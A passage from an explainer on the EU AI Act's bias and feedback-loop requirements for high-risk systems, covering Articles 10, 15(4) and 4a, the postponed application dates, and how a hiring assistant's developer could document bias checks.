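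Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, requiring developers to eliminate the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it as far as possible. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide to these requirements, gives the example of a hiring assistant that might recommend mostly men and then learn from the resulting interviews and hires.

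This rule covers only high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. It probably would not apply when a finished model's published output enters a later model's training data. Article 10 would apply to that data if the later system were high-risk, but ordinary image generators usually aren't.

Neither rule applies yet. Both were due to take effect for recruitment software and similar systems on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them a few days before that date. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates:

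| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. The standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into specific procedures. The Act itself doesn't set a maximum skew or choose a measure of bias, so a company could report whichever measure makes it look best. Jourdan and colleagues warned about this in 2023, when the Act was still a draft.

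The amendments make better group labels easier to obtain. Under Article 4a, companies may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This exception previously covered only developers of high-risk systems. It now also covers companies that use those systems, and developers and users of other AI systems and models. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. For systems that aren't high-risk, the article permits these bias checks but doesn't require them.

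Current tools could support part of a company's case under Article 10. If applicants have stated their own gender, a developer can calculate the measures for labelled tables and document the result, the baseline and any correction. This would show that the company looked for bias, but not that the data is free of it, especially if the labels are guesses or gender is linked to other details in the text.

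Article 15(4) is harder to satisfy with these tools, because a snapshot of a dataset doesn't show what caused a skew or whether it is growing. The developer of a hiring assistant would need to record which new training examples resulted from the assistant's recommendations, test every update on the same human-labelled applications, and report the errors for each group. Existing software can calculate the scores, but the developer has to keep the records and the test set, starting before the first update.
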